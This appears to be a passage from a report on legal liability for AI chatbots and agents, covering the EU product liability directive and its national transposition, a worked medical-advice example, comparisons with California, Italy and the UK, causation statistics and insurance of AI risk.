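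Under the directive, the relevant knowledge also includes what becomes known after release, for as long as the maker controls the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps that control. Once somebody publishes a method for finding the defect, the company can hardly claim that nobody could discover it.

Countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also exclude it for specific categories of product if this is proportionate and serves a public interest, but must then normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the old rules, and Hungary has limited its use for medicines. A country could presumably limit its use for some AI products too.

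### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. That count leaves out Germany's act, which appeared in the country's official gazette on 27 October, so at least three countries have finished.

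The delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive itself in a lawsuit against a private company. If a French user is injured before France passes its law, a French court would apply the existing law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible. The user might also have a claim against the French state for the delay.

The countries' versions differ even though the directive is meant to make their laws the same. Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulties that a claimant must face before a court presumes a defect. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties as well as the company being sued. Those third parties could include a regulator or a software supplier, so someone suing the seller of a chatbot might get evidence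 from the developer of its model. To protect trade secrets, an independent expert can first examine material such as source code and training data without the other side seeing it.

### A worked example: harmful medical advice

Suppose a woman has a painful, swollen calf after a long flight and describes it to a chatbot. The chatbot attributes the pain to a strained muscle and advises rest. She actually has a blood clot, which reaches her lungs four days later and causes permanent damage. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a similar real case, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a pulmonary embolism.

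| | Old EU rules | New EU rules | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Disputed | Yes, but information is not | Unsettled |
| What makes it defective? | Less safety than people are entitled to expect | The same, taking account of learning after sale | Consumer expectations, or risk against benefit |
| How does she get the company's records? | National rules, often narrow | Court order once the claim is plausible | Broad disclosure before trial |
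| Who proves the defect and its effect? | She does | She does, with presumptions in difficult cases | She proves that the design caused the injury; the company may have to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| What if an update caused the fault? | The company may escape if the defect arose after sale | The company remains liable if it controlled the update | The court would normally judge the version she used |
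| How long does she have to sue? | 3 years from knowledge, 10 at most | 3 years from knowledge, 10 at most (25 for slow injuries) | Usually 2 years |

Under the old European rules she would probably lose a strict liability claim, though she could still try to prove negligence under national law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

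Under the new rules, the company could argue that its chatbot also supplied only information, which the recitals exclude. The woman could reply that the chatbot is an AI system, which the recitals include, and that it was unsafe because it did not send someone with her symptoms to a doctor. Her argument seems better, because the chatbot based its advice on her symptoms, whereas the newspaper printed the same text for everybody. If all of a chatbot's replies counted as mere information, the rules would hardly apply to chatbots. But the Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

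In California she would face the same argument in the form Judge Conway gave it in *Garcia*, so her lawyers would describe the problem as a design fault, such as a missing check for urgent symptoms. They would also claim negligence, which does not depend on whether the chatbot is a product.

She would also have to show that the advice caused the damage. Suppose doctors agree that prompt treatment would have prevented it in 60% of such cases. An American court generally requires causation to be more likely than not, so she could win. At 40% she would normally lose, though some states compensate for a lost chance. Many European courts usually require a high degree of probability, so even 60% might be too low without the new presumptions. In either place, her compensation could fall if she carelessly ignored worsening symptoms.

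If the chatbot instead gave her the wrong deadline for an insurance claim and she lost €5,000, neither version of the European rules would cover the loss, although the new version would cover wages she lost because of the blood clot. In the United States, the economic loss rule would usually defeat a strict liability claim. She might still sue for breach of contract or for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. But Moffatt's claim was about his airline's own fares, whereas the developer of a general chatbot could argue that its terms warned her to check important facts.

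The new directive forbids terms that make customers bear the cost of injuries, but it doesn't affect such terms for lost money. Companies selling agents have noticed this difference. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, an American bank, makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### Proposals to close the gaps

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault under national law, which can include discrimination and, in some countries, financial loss. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a shift from liability towards rules that companies must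 follow in advance.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 reopened the argument over liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament. Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member, also discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal.

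Kokalari's objection is reasonable as a warning about overlapping laws, but the AI Act doesn't compensate people who are harmed. It allows regulators to fine the company responsible. The product directive also leaves some harm uncompensated. For example, it would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it.

Italy has acted on its own, with a decree in force since 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq, the decree creates no new strict liability but makes existing claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose logs and risk documents. If it refuses without justification, they may treat some of the claimant's allegations as admitted. When a claim is based on a breach of the AI Act, courts presume that the breach caused the damage unless the company proves otherwise. Complying with the Act doesn't by itself protect a company from liability.

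The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, still uses a 1987 law based on the old European rules. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and a final report should follow late that year. The government would then decide whether to legislate. Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU directive under a separate agreement, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September.

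### Liability as the main remedy

Some people think that liability should be the main way to govern AI products. A regulator has to decide in advance what to prohibit, which is difficult when nobody knows how a product will behave, while a court can wait to see what happened. Liability also gives the company, which knows more about the product than any regulator, a reason to look for problems it might have to pay for.

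This argument favours strict liability over negligence. In a negligence case, a company can benefit from never having looked for problems. Under strict liability, ignorance is no defence unless nobody could have discovered the defect. A company that expects to pay for all the damage also has more reason to withdraw a faulty product quickly.

The main weakness of liability is delay. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most American claims. The settlement equaled about two years' sales of the drug and came after many of the patients had died. The Raines sued in August 2025 and were still waiting for a verdict 15 months later. Settlements bring money sooner than verdicts, but the public may learn little about the fault.

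Causation is a more fundamental problem. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people in some group have a psychotic episode each year, and that the figure is 15 among similar people who use a certain chatbot heavily. If the chatbot causes the difference, it causes five of the 15 episodes, or a third. More generally, if a product multiplies a risk by *R*, the share of cases it causes is 1 − 1/*R*, which is more than half only if *R* is greater than two.

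In this example *R* is 1.5. Each of the 15 people has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the chatbot, so under the usual standard none could win on these statistics alone, and the company would pay nothing for five injuries. If *R* were three, all the victims could win, and the company would pay for some episodes that would have happened anyway. Evidence from the conversations can help show which episodes the chatbot caused, but a presumption of causation mostly shifts this difficulty from the victims to the company.

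Many people also never sue, because the loss is small or they don't know that an AI product caused it. Public authorities can sometimes act for them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Such cases can lead to penalties and product changes, but the people harmed don't necessarily receive the money.

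Liability could also make companies too cautious. Suppose a chatbot correctly sends 1,000 people to hospital and wrongly reassures ten. The company may have to pay the ten but earns little from helping the thousand, so it might stop the chatbot from answering medical questions. Under the risk-benefit test, a jury can consider those benefits, at least in principle. It is less clear that a jury can do so under a test based on what consumers expect.

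### Makers who cannot pay, and insurance

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a start-up with $10 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the start-up can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. A precaution that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $5 million a year but save the start-up only $50,000, so the start-up has no financial reason to take it.

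Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that has to pay for the damage will charge more for a dangerous product and may insist on tests before covering it. Insurance would also leave money for victims if the maker went bankrupt.

But insurers are wary of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A general liability policy with the broadest of these exclusions doesn't cover injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an even wider exclusion for some professional and directors' policies, covering almost any use of AI. A business that puts a chatbot on its website should therefore check whether its policy covers harm the chatbot causes. Some specialist insurers do sell cover for AI errors.

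Insurers' caution is understandable, because the losses may all come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120, and can set a price with confidence. If all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the average is still 100 claims a year. But the insurer would have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other, when it would owe $10 billion.

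Italy's decree makes existing insurance easier to claim on. An injured person can ask the company whether it is insured, and the company must disclose the policy and the insurer within 30 days. The person can then sue the insurer directly, up to the limits of the policy. This doesn't help if the company is uninsured or the policy excludes AI.

The EU directive lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover anything because the responsible company is insolvent or no longer exists. When the German parliament adopted its new law, it also made a non-binding request that the government study compulsory insurance for the European representatives of foreign manufacturers and a privately funded compensation fund. Such a fund could pay victims even when a maker has disappeared, but if every company contributed the same amount, careful companies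 would subsidize careless ones. To avoid this, contributions would have to rise with each product's risk, which requires evidence about rates of harm that few companies publish.
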